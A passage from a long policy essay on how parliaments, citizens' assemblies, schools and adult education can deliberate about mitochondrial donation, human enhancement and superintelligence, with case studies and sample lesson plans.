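In the open questionnaire, by contrast, more responses opposed the techniques than supported them. Center for Genetics and Society's *Broad Public Support for "3-Parent Babies" and Crossing the Human Germline?* reports that, of 1,235 responses to the main question, 349 accepted both techniques, 106 accepted them with caveats and 502 rejected them. The rejections were 41% of all responses and 52% of those in these three groups, so the Center, which opposed the techniques, was right that the majority disagreed only if the remaining responses are excluded.

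Ministers had good reason to give the questionnaire less weight as a measure of public opinion. Its respondents were self-selected, and many opponents objected to any manipulation of embryos, a position around which campaigns can mobilise people. The workshops and the survey, by contrast, were designed to reflect the population. But calling the overall result "general support" oversimplified it. In a statement of July 2013, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Mitochondria replacement* (2013), the government did acknowledge that many respondents had "significant reservations on ethical grounds".

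By the next consultation, ministers considered the principle settled and had moved on to the details. The UK government's *Serious mitochondrial disease* reports 1,857 responses to the draft regulations, four out of five of which simply supported or opposed the principle. Opponents could still take their objections to Parliament, where the parties let members vote according to conscience.

The first results came ten years after the vote. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* reports that 22 women began treatment and eight became pregnant. Eight babies had been born alive, including identical twins, and one pregnancy was continuing. The share of mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood that was faulty ranged from undetectable to 16%, so the technique reduces the risk of disease but does not always remove it. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive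 Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* adds that the HFEA had approved 32 applications, refused none and had four still to decide. Nobody will know for many years how healthy the children will be as adults, and it will take even longer to learn about the health of any children the girls have.

### What superintelligence lacks

The British process worked partly because the question was narrow. Parliament had to decide about one kind of treatment for one group of diseases, and participants could meet the patients. A regulator was also ready to license each case, so a yes vote did not make the technique available to anyone who wanted it. There was also enough time to deliberate, as more than four years passed between the request to ministers in November 2010 and the final votes. During those years the technique could not improve itself, as an AI system might.

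The legal starting point mattered as much. British law already prohibited the treatment, so it stayed illegal during any delay, and its supporters had to make the case for change. With AI the burden is reversed, because a company may go ahead while parliament is still debating, and the people who want limits have to win the vote.

A legislature could regulate superintelligence partly on the model of the 2008 amendment on mitochondrial donation, in which Parliament agreed on a procedure years before the treatment was ready. An equivalent law might forbid companies to train or run AI that can carry out a whole research project without people, unless both chambers approve regulations after a public dialogue. Enforcing it would require inspectors who can test for that ability, and a company could still move abroad. But the prohibition would stay in force while an assembly deliberated and until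 legislators voted to lift it.

The case also provides limited evidence about enhancement, because participants supported the treatment on the condition that its only purpose was a healthy child. A minister who cited the 2012 dialogue as a precedent for editing embryos to improve memory would be using the participants' approval to justify something they had expressly excluded.

### What parliaments can set up in advance

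In September 2020 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly adopted the resolution that Schennach had drafted. It has no legal force, but it invites national parliaments to:

- make more use of public debate in their own decisions, and train their members to do so
- explore what debate across party lines can achieve, for example by setting up committees for the future
- consider parliamentary technology assessment, with a requirement to include public debate

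The requirement in the last item matters because an assessment office can advise legislators for decades without asking citizens anything. In the report behind the resolution, Schennach also praises France for reviewing its bioethics law periodically. Before one such review, the national ethics committee ran a public debate in 2018 and reported the results to the government. The Netherlands did something similar in 2019, when 11 organisations began a series of dialogues on editing embryos to inform parliament's debate on its Embryo Act. A fixed review date helps because nobody has to persuade a busy government to reopen the subject. For AI, the law could bring the next review forward whenever systems pass an agreed test.

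Finland has the best-known committee for the future. Its parliament first appointed one in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Like other committees, it has members from different parties, 17 in all, but it rarely deals with bills. The government has to present a report on the long-term future once in each parliamentary term, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. It also studies new technologies, and in 2021 it questioned the AI language model GPT-3 at a hearing.

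Committee members can discuss a distant subject more freely when they are not about to vote on a law, and they can return to it year after year. But with no vote on a law, other committees can also ignore their conclusions. A committee like this could receive an assembly's report on superintelligence, question ministers about it and check on progress after the assembly ends. It could not do the assembly's work, because its members are politicians who need not consult the public.

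### Three governments ask about AI

Governments have already held ordinary consultations about AI. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined those held by Australia, Colombia and the United States, partly because all three published the comments. For each country, they sorted the respondents into groups and asked how the government had reached people, what it had told them, who replied and whether the replies had any effect. They then placed each government on a standard scale of public participation that runs from informing people to letting them decide.

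| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Supporting responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | A national roadmap for ethical AI |
| Open for comment | Nine weeks in 2023 | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
| Visible effect | The interim response tied some comments to measures, including a temporary expert group | None traced to particular comments | None highlighted in the final text |

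That is roughly one response for every 50,000 Australians, one for every 700,000 Colombians and one for every million Americans. None of the governments advertised widely. The US government asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. In Colombia, the ministry did not attach the draft roadmap to its call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry published the final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. When Moreno wrote to the ministry, it replied that staff had carefully analysed the comments and included relevant contributions.

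Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems right for Colombia and the United States but a little harsh on Australia, which held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 roundtables, and explained which suggestions had led to which measures. Their method can detect influence only if officials left a written trace, so it would miss a comment that quietly changed a civil servant's mind.

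The participants had no chance to deliberate, and the subject was AI in general. The findings still matter for superintelligence, because an assembly's report would go to the same ministries. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which only 32% of people thought their government was likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

### What legislators have done about superintelligence

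Some elected representatives have taken up the subject without waiting for an assembly. In 2026 a group of Canadian MPs and senators signed a statement organised by ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. They want Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit it, and they compare the danger of extinction with that of nuclear war. The signatories include Liberals, Conservatives and an independent, and one member signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs. Two of the Liberals, Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, are former environment ministers.

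ControlAI had already run a similar campaign in Britain, which more than 100 MPs and peers had joined by December 2025. In their statement, they warned that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security, but they asked for less than the Canadian signatories did. They called on the government to keep the Labour Party's promise, made before the 2024 election, of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

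In the United States, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to federal testing before release. It would also require officials to give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. On the same day, California's governor signed a law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Unlike the statements and the Senate bill, this law places binding duties on companies, though it does not prohibit superintelligence.

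A politician risks little by signing a statement, and none of these signatures commits anyone to a particular vote. But they do show concern across party lines, and they give an assembly's organisers people to approach. An assembly could also help the Canadian signatories. A country that wants to verify what others are doing must allow inspectors at home, and citizens could say which inspections they would accept and what Canada should give up to get an agreement.

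### Money after the assembly goes home

Companies can't easily lobby an assembly chosen by lottery, but they can lobby the legislators who receive its report. A member of one of the groups that helped organise the French convention told DW that a proposed tax on heavily polluting vehicles disappeared after manufacturers complained.

AI companies and their investors have raised money for such fights. Leading the Future, an American campaign fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes what it regards as excessive regulation, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Advocacy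 groups also have large donors. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the Future of Life Institute, which launched the Statement on Superintelligence.

Companies disagree about regulation, so industry money does not all support the same side. But Anthropic's donation doesn't make it neutral, because it builds the systems that would be regulated and could meet some safety rules more easily than a small rival. Voters in a contested district may see advertisements from both sides without knowing what an assembly recommended.

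Schennach proposes letting lobbyists into public debates as experts, balanced by experts with other views, and recording their answers separately from those of ordinary citizens. A legislative committee that later drops a recommendation could similarly publish which organisations had asked it to do so and whether they had given money to any of its members.

### Why transhumanist parties won few votes

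Supporters of radical enhancement have also run for office. Zoltan Istvan founded the Transhumanist Party in the United States in October 2014 and ran for president in 2016. Roland Benedikter, a political analyst whom Siepmann and McIntosh interviewed during the campaign, describes three aims: to give scientists the means to overcome ageing and death within 15 to 20 years, to create a culture that welcomes radical technology, and to protect citizens from its misuse.

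Istvan was not on the ballot in any state. In Britain, Alexander Karran stood on a transhumanist platform in Liverpool Walton at the 2015 general election and received 56 votes. A German party devoted to anti-ageing research won about 0.1% of the national vote in 2021.

The voting systems explain some of this. American states make it hard for a new party to get on the ballot, and a British candidate must win the most votes in a district. The German result suggests that the message was also a problem, because Germany gives seats in proportion to votes and the party still fell far short of the 5% it needed. Benedikter noticed that the American programme contradicted itself, since people who want radical technology as fast as possible are badly placed to set limits on it. He also thought that Istvan's philosophy, in which a transhumanist must put their own survival first, conflicted with politics,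 which is about living together. Most voters also have to choose a government that will deal with this year's hospital queues, so they can easily put off thinking about a promise about death in 2035.

Someone might like the idea of a memory implant but still choose a candidate based on tax policy, so few votes for pro-enhancement candidates do not mean that people reject every enhancement. Election results are therefore a poor substitute for deliberation about enhancement, where people can consider one technology at a time.

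Benedikter expected the party to matter by influencing the large parties, as the American Greens had influenced some Democrats. Transhumanists have tended to do better inside ordinary parties. Giuseppe Vatinno, an Italian transhumanist, entered parliament in 2012 as a member of an anti-corruption party, and Istvan later sought office as a Libertarian and as a Republican. When a party's programme doesn't mention enhancement, voters can't easily tell how much a candidate's views on it will matter. Journalists could use an assembly's published recommendations to ask every candidate specific questions.

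### Do assemblies strengthen representatives or bypass them?

Critics of assemblies point out that voters can remove a member of parliament but not a member of an assembly. If 100 people chosen by lottery can decide whether a country allows superintelligence, everyone else loses the influence elections give them. A government can also use an assembly to avoid a difficult decision, or convene one only when it expects to like the answer.

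Schennach replies that elected representatives remain responsible for deciding but listen more carefully first. He adds that, according to evaluations, participants often expect to see that someone considered their conclusions, but don't expect politicians to follow them exactly. Something close to this happened in Ireland, where the committee rejected two popular recommendations in a recorded vote and the referendum still went ahead with the support of most parties' leaders.

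The French convention fits the critics' case better. Macron made his promise without involving members of parliament, and treated parliament as a place to deliver the citizens' proposals. When he filtered the proposals himself, the citizens felt cheated and parliament had gained nothing. So assemblies are more likely to strengthen representatives when the legislature commissions them and has to answer in public, and more likely to bypass representatives when a president or minister makes promises on the legislature's behalf.

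Politicians can also take part. Ireland's earlier Convention on the Constitution had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, and its recommendation on same-sex marriage led to a successful referendum in 2015. The politicians could explain the convention's reasoning to their colleagues afterwards. However, practised speakers may dominate the discussions, which would be worse on superintelligence because a confident politician may know no more about it than anyone else. An organiser could let legislators attend the evidence sessions but ask them to leave before the citizens draft their recommendations.

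### Signs that lawmakers are ignoring the result

A government that refuses a recommendation and gives its reasons has not ignored it. The following signs are more worrying, and members of the public can check most of them without inside knowledge:

- The final policy appears within days of the consultation and matches the draft, as in Colombia. Comparing the two texts takes an afternoon.
- Ministers praise the participants but can't name one thing that they changed.
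- The government counts proposals as "under way" without dates or budgets. Ask for the number it has completed as written.
- It adopts the recommendations that cost companies nothing and sends the rest for further study.
- The reply covers "themes" and skips individual recommendations, so nobody can tell which ones the government refused.
- The promised vote has no date, or an election will come first and no other party has agreed to hold it.
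- The government approves the thing under discussion while the assembly is still meeting, for instance by licensing a data centre or extending an implant trial to healthy volunteers.

Before they disperse, members can choose a few people to meet the responsible committee after six months and again after a year. The organiser should pay for those meetings from the original budget, since a government that has lost interest is unlikely to fund them later.

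## Preparing citizens in schools and adult education

Lawmakers can drop an assembly's recommendations more easily if most voters have never thought about the subject. Members of the 2008 American forum and the 2025 Swiss assembly both asked for more public education. But a school can teach a great deal about AI or the brain without preparing anyone to decide what society should do with either.

### Use, understanding and judgement

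Lessons about a technology can have three aims, which people often confuse:

| Aim | With AI, a pupil can | With a memory drug, a pupil can |
|---|---|---|
| Use | get a chatbot to find the weak points in an essay | follow the instructions on the packet |
| Understanding | explain why the chatbot sometimes invents facts | explain what the drug does in the brain |
| Judgement | argue whether a company may build a superintelligence, and who should decide | argue whether healthy people may take it before an exam |

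Understanding AI helps people judge what should be done with it, because someone who believes that AI is always right will misjudge the risks. But understanding isn't enough, since even an excellent programmer may never have considered whether anyone should build a superintelligence. At the 2008 forum, people's knowledge scores did not predict their final opinions. A pensioner may have good reasons for not wanting a chatbot to decide her benefits, even if she has never used one. One practical reason for schools to favour teaching use and understanding over judgement is that teachers can mark the answers right or wrong.

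### Technological citizenship

The Rathenau Institute calls what citizens need "technological citizenship". In the essay that linked it to human enhancement, van Keulen and van Est define it as the rights and duties that let citizens benefit from technology and protect them from its risks. Citizens should understand how profiling and self-learning algorithms work, and be ready to resist unwanted influence. They should also be able to take part in decisions at every stage, from research to application, which requires judgement.

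The essay gives an example of how private choices can need public discussion. If a few couples end a pregnancy after a test for Down's syndrome, society stays much the same, but if nearly all do, a country may end up with hardly any people with Down's syndrome without ever having discussed whether it wanted that. Pupils who discuss only each couple's rights will miss this effect on society.

Van Keulen and van Est want this education to begin in primary school. They also warn that technological citizenship is "an empty shell" without institutions that protect people's rights and organise public debate. So if a class writes recommendations, somebody should already have agreed to read them.

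The Rathenau Instituut later tried out a way of talking to young people about technology. *Wat betekent tech voor jou?* (2025) describes conversations with secondary pupils in Amsterdam, who rated seven statements from 1 to 10 and then gave examples from their own lives. One statement was about being able to stop using technology when it gets in the way of their goals. Most pupils felt competent with everyday technology and related it mainly to their private lives. One pupil who felt well informed about AI said, in Dutch, "We can't do anything about it."

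None of the seven statements is about what society should allow, although the follow-up questions can lead there, so even this exercise focuses more on personal use. The researchers also noticed that pupils censored themselves in front of classmates and spoke more freely one to one, so pupils may also hold back in a class debate. The institute is still investigating how to develop technological citizenship in young people and how to tell whether it is developing. EPTA's *Technological Citizenship* lists the project as ending in December 2026.

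### What the frameworks expect of pupils

UNESCO's *AI competency framework for students*, published in 2024, contains 12 competencies. Half concern AI techniques and system design, and the rest concern ethics and a "human-centred mindset". The competency closest to judgement is "citizenship in the era of AI".

The European Commission and the OECD launched the final version of their own framework for primary and secondary schools in June 2026. The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) sets out 19 competences under four headings: Engage with AI, Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI. Most concern use and understanding. These come closest to judgement:

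- Analyse how well a use of AI "aligns with ethical principles and human values".
- "Decide whether to use AI systems based on the nature of the task."
- "Improve AI systems to address and promote human well-being and societal benefit."

In each case the pupil decides whether to use an existing system or how to improve it, but not whether anyone should have built it. In the launch announcement, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, Rowe (2026) adds that refusing to use AI can be a responsible choice. That is useful advice about homework, but one person's refusal would not protect them from a superintelligence that somebody else built.

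Teachers can still find openings for deliberation. The OECD and European Union want pupils to see AI as "deliberate and human-driven, rather than inevitable". In one exercise, advanced learners study how data centres affect different communities and then identify suitable policies. In another, the teacher calls out everyday tasks and pupils walk to a corner of the room labelled "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure". They defend their choice and change corners if someone convinces them. The same exercise would work for a law on embryo editing, with corners labelled "Allow", "Allow on conditions", "Forbid" and "Not sure".

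The OECD will also test media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, its international survey of 15-year-olds. ACER, the Australian organisation that will run the survey, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of the test's framework, defines five competences. Pupils should be able to find and use digital content and AI tools, judge how far to trust what they find, work with others online, and make their own content. The fifth, which applies to all the others, is to think about the ethics of what they do online and act responsibly.

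The expert group recommends spending half the test time on judging and making content. The ethical competence includes considering "accountability, fairness, and respect for human values", but the draft's example of a trade-off for a mid-level pupil is saving time versus cheating. Citizenship is one of five possible purposes for the tasks, so the test could include a question about public rules.

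None of the competences in these three frameworks mentions superintelligence. *AI Literacy and Philosophical Research on Artificial Superintelligence*, a review presented in Los Angeles in April 2026, found that the subject has been largely absent from school AI literacy, although philosophers and computer scientists have given it sustained attention.

The European framework may even steer pupils away from thinking about superintelligence. Its German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), includes among the facts pupils should know that AI lacks critical thinking and originality and only simulates them. Pupils who learn this may conclude that superintelligence is impossible, although AI already carries out part of a leading company's research. The list also includes the statement that AI should be regulated, which is a political opinion, even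 if most people may agree with it. Teachers could present both statements as questions.

### Where enhancement appears in school

Enhancement has no comparable framework, so schools teach it in separate subjects. In England, the exam board AQA expects 16-year-olds studying biology to make informed judgements about embryo screening. Its sixth-form course in religious studies covers "designer babies", and its physical education course covers performance-enhancing drugs.

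A pupil could take all three courses without ever comparing drug use in sport with drug use in exams. If it is cheating for a runner to take a drug that helps them perform, is it also cheating for an exam candidate? Does it matter that the runner is competing for a medal and the candidate for a university place? A biology teacher and a sports teacher could cover these questions together in one afternoon.

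### Teaching a question that has no agreed answer

In socio-scientific issues teaching, pupils learn science through a public dispute that science alone cannot settle. Zohar and Nemet tested a 12-lesson unit of this kind in Israel (*Fostering Students' Knowledge and Argumentation Skills Through Dilemmas in Human Genetics*, 2002). Pupils discussed cases such as whether to have a genetic test, and teachers showed them how to build an argument. The comparison classes learned genetics in the usual way.

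Structured controversy is a stricter method, which David and Roger Johnson developed at the University of Minnesota. Pupils work in groups of four:

1. One pair prepares the case for a proposal and the other prepares the case against, whatever they personally believe.
2. Each pair presents its case while the other takes notes.
3. The pairs question each other's evidence.
4. They swap sides, and each presents the other's case as convincingly as it can.
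5. All four drop their assigned positions and write a joint conclusion, noting anything they still disagree about.

In this exercise, pupils have to state the other side's case well and then work with the people who first presented it. In an ordinary debate they try to win, so they have little reason to admit that the other side has a point. *Energizing Learning* (Johnson and Johnson, 2009) combined the results of many studies.

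A classroom mini-public adds witnesses and a real recipient for the students' recommendations. In 2022 Ireland held an assembly on biodiversity loss for 35 children and teenagers aged 7 to 17, who made recommendations to the government. The assembly shows that young children can take part, but it had no comparison group, so it cannot show what they gained. Unlike the members of a mini-public, students in a school class are not selected to reflect the population, and they can't leave if they dislike the subject.

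Two other sets of trials are relevant. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, tested Philosophy for Children, in which primary pupils discuss open questions as a group. In Sweden, Persson and colleagues (2020) compared deliberative lessons with ordinary teaching in *Does Deliberative Education Increase Civic Competence?*

The effect sizes in the table measure the difference between groups in standard deviations. With an effect size of 0.40, the average pupil taught by the method does better than about 66% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the effect size were zero.

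| Trial | Participants | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic dilemmas, 2002 | 186 pupils aged about 14 or 15, in nine classes | Correct use of specific biology in arguments | Rose from about 16% of pupils to just over half, with no rise in the comparison classes |
| Structured controversy, 2009 | Pupils and students in many, mostly small, studies | Achievement, and understanding another person's view | 0.40 and 0.22 compared with debate; 0.68 and 0.91 compared with groups that sought quick agreement |
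| Philosophy for Children, 2015 | About 3,200 pupils in 48 schools | Reading and mathematics | 0.12 and 0.10 |
| Philosophy for Children, 2021 | 198 schools | Reading | No evidence of an effect |
| Deliberative lessons in Sweden, 2020 | More than 1,000 upper-secondary pupils | Civic competence, including political knowledge | No evidence of an effect |

The best results come from small studies and from research by the inventors of structured controversy, while the larger trials found little or no effect. The Swedish experiment is the most worrying for supporters of classroom mini-publics because it tested something similar. The reading tests are less relevant, since a child could become much better at weighing reasons without reading any better.

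No trial appears to have tested these methods in lessons about superintelligence, or followed pupils into adulthood to see whether they judge technologies differently. Schools therefore shouldn't promise parents better grades or better citizens. A more modest reason to use the methods is that pupils will have to judge technologies as adults, and a few lessons let them practise without taking much time.

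### Six lessons on memory drugs

The class considers this question:

> Suppose a healthy pupil wants to take a drug that may improve memory. Should our school forbid it, allow it with conditions, or let families decide?

Before the first lesson, the head teacher promises to answer the class's recommendations in writing within a month.

1. **First answers.** Pupils privately write down an answer, one reason, and how sure they are from 0 to 10. The teacher keeps these. The class then sorts the statements on a fact sheet into things researchers have found, things people predict and things the teacher has made up.
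2. **Preparation.** In groups of four, a coin toss decides which pair argues for allowing the drug on conditions and which for forbidding it. Each pair finds its three best reasons and the weakest point in its own case.
3. **Presenting and swapping.** The pairs present, question each other and change sides. The teacher checks whether each pair recognises its own case when it hears the other pair present it.
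4. **Joint statements.** Each group writes what it agrees on, what it doesn't, and what evidence would change its mind. A group might agree to forbid the drug in exams but disagree about using it for revision.
5. **Witnesses and a vote.** A pharmacist, an exams officer and an adult who takes medicine for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder answer questions. The class votes in secret on each recommendation.
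6. **Looking back.** Pupils answer the original question again and compare this with their first answer. Two of them take the results, including the minority's reasons, to the head.

The fact sheet needs recent research. Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined experiments on healthy adults and found that methylphenidate, the active ingredient of Ritalin, improved recall with an effect size of 0.43. Modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, had an effect size of only 0.12 on thinking overall. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 adults such drugs or a dummy pill before a set of hard puzzles. The participants tried harder on the drugs but worked less effectively. Both studies tested adults, so the sheet should state that the results can't show whether the drugs help or harm healthy teenagers.

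Some pupils will already be taking one of these drugs on prescription. The teacher should tell the class that nobody has to discuss their own health, and that taking someone else's medicine is dangerous and usually illegal. Pupils who don't speak freely in groups can write their questions to the witnesses on unsigned cards.

### The same lessons on superintelligence

A head teacher can change the school's rules on medicines but can't decide whether anyone builds a superintelligence. A class that recommended a worldwide ban would be sending it to someone with no power to act. It is better to begin with something the school controls:

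> Our school is choosing an AI tutor. Some of the companies that offer one are also trying to build AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks. Should we refuse to buy from them, buy only on certain conditions, or ignore this when we choose?

The coin toss now decides who argues for refusing and who argues for buying on conditions. To argue well, pupils have to consider whether superintelligence would be good or bad, because there would be no reason to refuse a good tutor over a harmless project. One pair might argue that such a system could find cures that human scientists have failed to find, and the other that nobody knows how to keep control of it.

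In the fourth lesson, each group decides twice, first assuming a 1% chance of disaster and then a 20% chance. If its decision changes, the group has learned that its members disagree less about values than about the size of the risk. If the decision stays the same, more technical information might not have changed it.

No witness has lived with a superintelligence, so the class could instead hear from a programmer who now supervises AI, a critic who thinks the subject distracts from present harms, and the person who buys the school's software. In the last lesson, the pupils discuss whether the law should forbid superintelligence, permit it on conditions or leave it unregulated, and send their reasons to their member of parliament.

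### Indoctrination and fear

Parents may worry that teachers will pass on their own fear of AI or enthusiasm for it. Arguments on both sides reduce this risk, but whoever writes the fact sheet can still slant it. The Beutelsbach consensus, a standard for politics teachers in Germany since 1976, is useful here. Under it, teachers must not overwhelm pupils with an opinion, must present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship or politics, and must help pupils work out their own interests. English law similarly requires schools to present opposing political views in a balanced way.

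Teachers need to be balanced only on disputed questions, such as when superintelligence might arrive and whether anyone should want it. They should state plainly that it does not yet exist and that leading companies are trying to build it.

The risk of frightening pupils is a more serious objection, because a lesson that mentions human extinction could upset a ten-year-old and change nothing. The organisers of the AILit Framework, a project of the Commission and the OECD, count anxiety about AI among the barriers to teaching it. But some anxiety about superintelligence is reasonable, and many teenagers already see the worst predictions online and have nobody to discuss them with. Younger children can discuss who should be able to switch off a robot, and lessons about extinction can wait until secondary school. The Amsterdam pupil's remark suggests that powerlessness needs as much attention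 as fear. That is a good reason to let pupils write to people who have promised to reply, though research has not yet shown that this helps.

### Who trains the teachers and pays for the materials

The OECD's 2024 survey of teachers, which the OECD and European Union cite, found that one in three used AI and three in four said they lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with it. Nearly 40% had received some training. These figures cover only the use of AI in lessons, and teachers who have learned to use it may still feel unable to lead a discussion about how to control it.

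Teachers can run these lessons without predicting the future of AI if they have a reliable fact sheet, practice in chairing an argument, and permission to say "I don't know". A science teacher and a history or politics teacher could share the work. Classes should discuss the memory drug first, because the facts are simpler and the school can act on the result.

AI companies have offered to fund training. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised $23 million for an academy run by the American Federation of Teachers, a union. CodeAI, formerly Code.org, managed the project behind the European framework and did research and drafting for it. CodeAI's donors have included Microsoft, Amazon and Google. One of the framework's experts, who left the group in March 2025, worked for the computer maker Lenovo. A company that sells AI has a much stronger interest in lessons about using AI well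 than in lessons about whether to build it, though none of these ties proves that anyone slanted the text.

Material from campaigners who want a ban has the opposite weakness. Teachers can check any lesson pack by looking for the answer its funder would like least. If a company's pack omits prohibition as an option, or a campaign's pack omits patients who might be cured, the teacher can add what is missing. The European framework expects advanced pupils to analyse how companies and institutions build AI to serve particular interests, and a class could start by analysing its own worksheet in the same way.

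### Too slow for AI

Most pupils who take the PISA test in 2029 will not be able to vote until the 2030s. Countries are unlikely to see the results before 2030, and would still have to rewrite their curricula and train their teachers after that. AI may be running long research projects well before then. School lessons might come in time for many decisions about enhancement, since embryo editing still needs years of research, but too late for the first laws on superintelligence.

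Adults can already vote, and adult education can start within months because no ministry has to approve a curriculum. Denmark has the best-known tradition. Its folk high schools grew out of the ideas of N. F. S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century pastor who wanted ordinary people to be able to take part in public life. The first opened in 1844, and there are now more than 70. Students live at the school for between a week and most of a year, without exams or grades. Danish law makes democratic education part of the schools' purpose.

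These schools are unusually well suited to developing judgement, because students don't have to give the answer an examiner wants, and people who disagree in the morning eat lunch together. A two-week summer course could cover both technologies and leave time to visit a fertility clinic and a data centre. But students choose to attend, pay part of the cost and need time off, so the schools reach few shift workers or parents of small children.

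Sweden has used a cheaper form, the study circle, in which about ten people meet regularly to discuss a subject without a lecturer. In 1974, before deciding whether to expand nuclear power, the government paid adult education associations to run circles on energy. About 80,000 people took part, roughly 1% of the population. Many remained uncertain afterwards, which disappointed politicians who had hoped for a clear answer. But when a technology may be impossible to reverse, uncertainty among people who have studied it is useful because it supports a slower decision.

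Online courses reach more people. More than a million have signed up for Elements of AI, a free course that the University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor launched in 2018. It mainly teaches people to understand AI. Its original text called it naive to think that a conscious superintelligence could emerge by accident from ordinary AI development. Anyone using the course to prepare citizens for a decision would need to add the opposing case and give learners a way to debate with one another.

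Adult education tends to attract people who are already well educated. Organisers can reach others by holding circles during working hours, with trade unions and employers sharing the cost, or in libraries, care homes and mosques. The Rathenau Institute designed its conversation method for librarians as well as teachers. However, it has tested the method's statements only on secondary pupils and expects other groups to need different ones.

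Study circles work best while a citizens' assembly is meeting. They could use the assembly's briefing and watch recordings of its witnesses, and each circle could send the assembly one question it has missed. If the recommendations later go to a referendum, tens of thousands of voters will have heard the same evidence as the assembly's members and can explain it to their neighbours.
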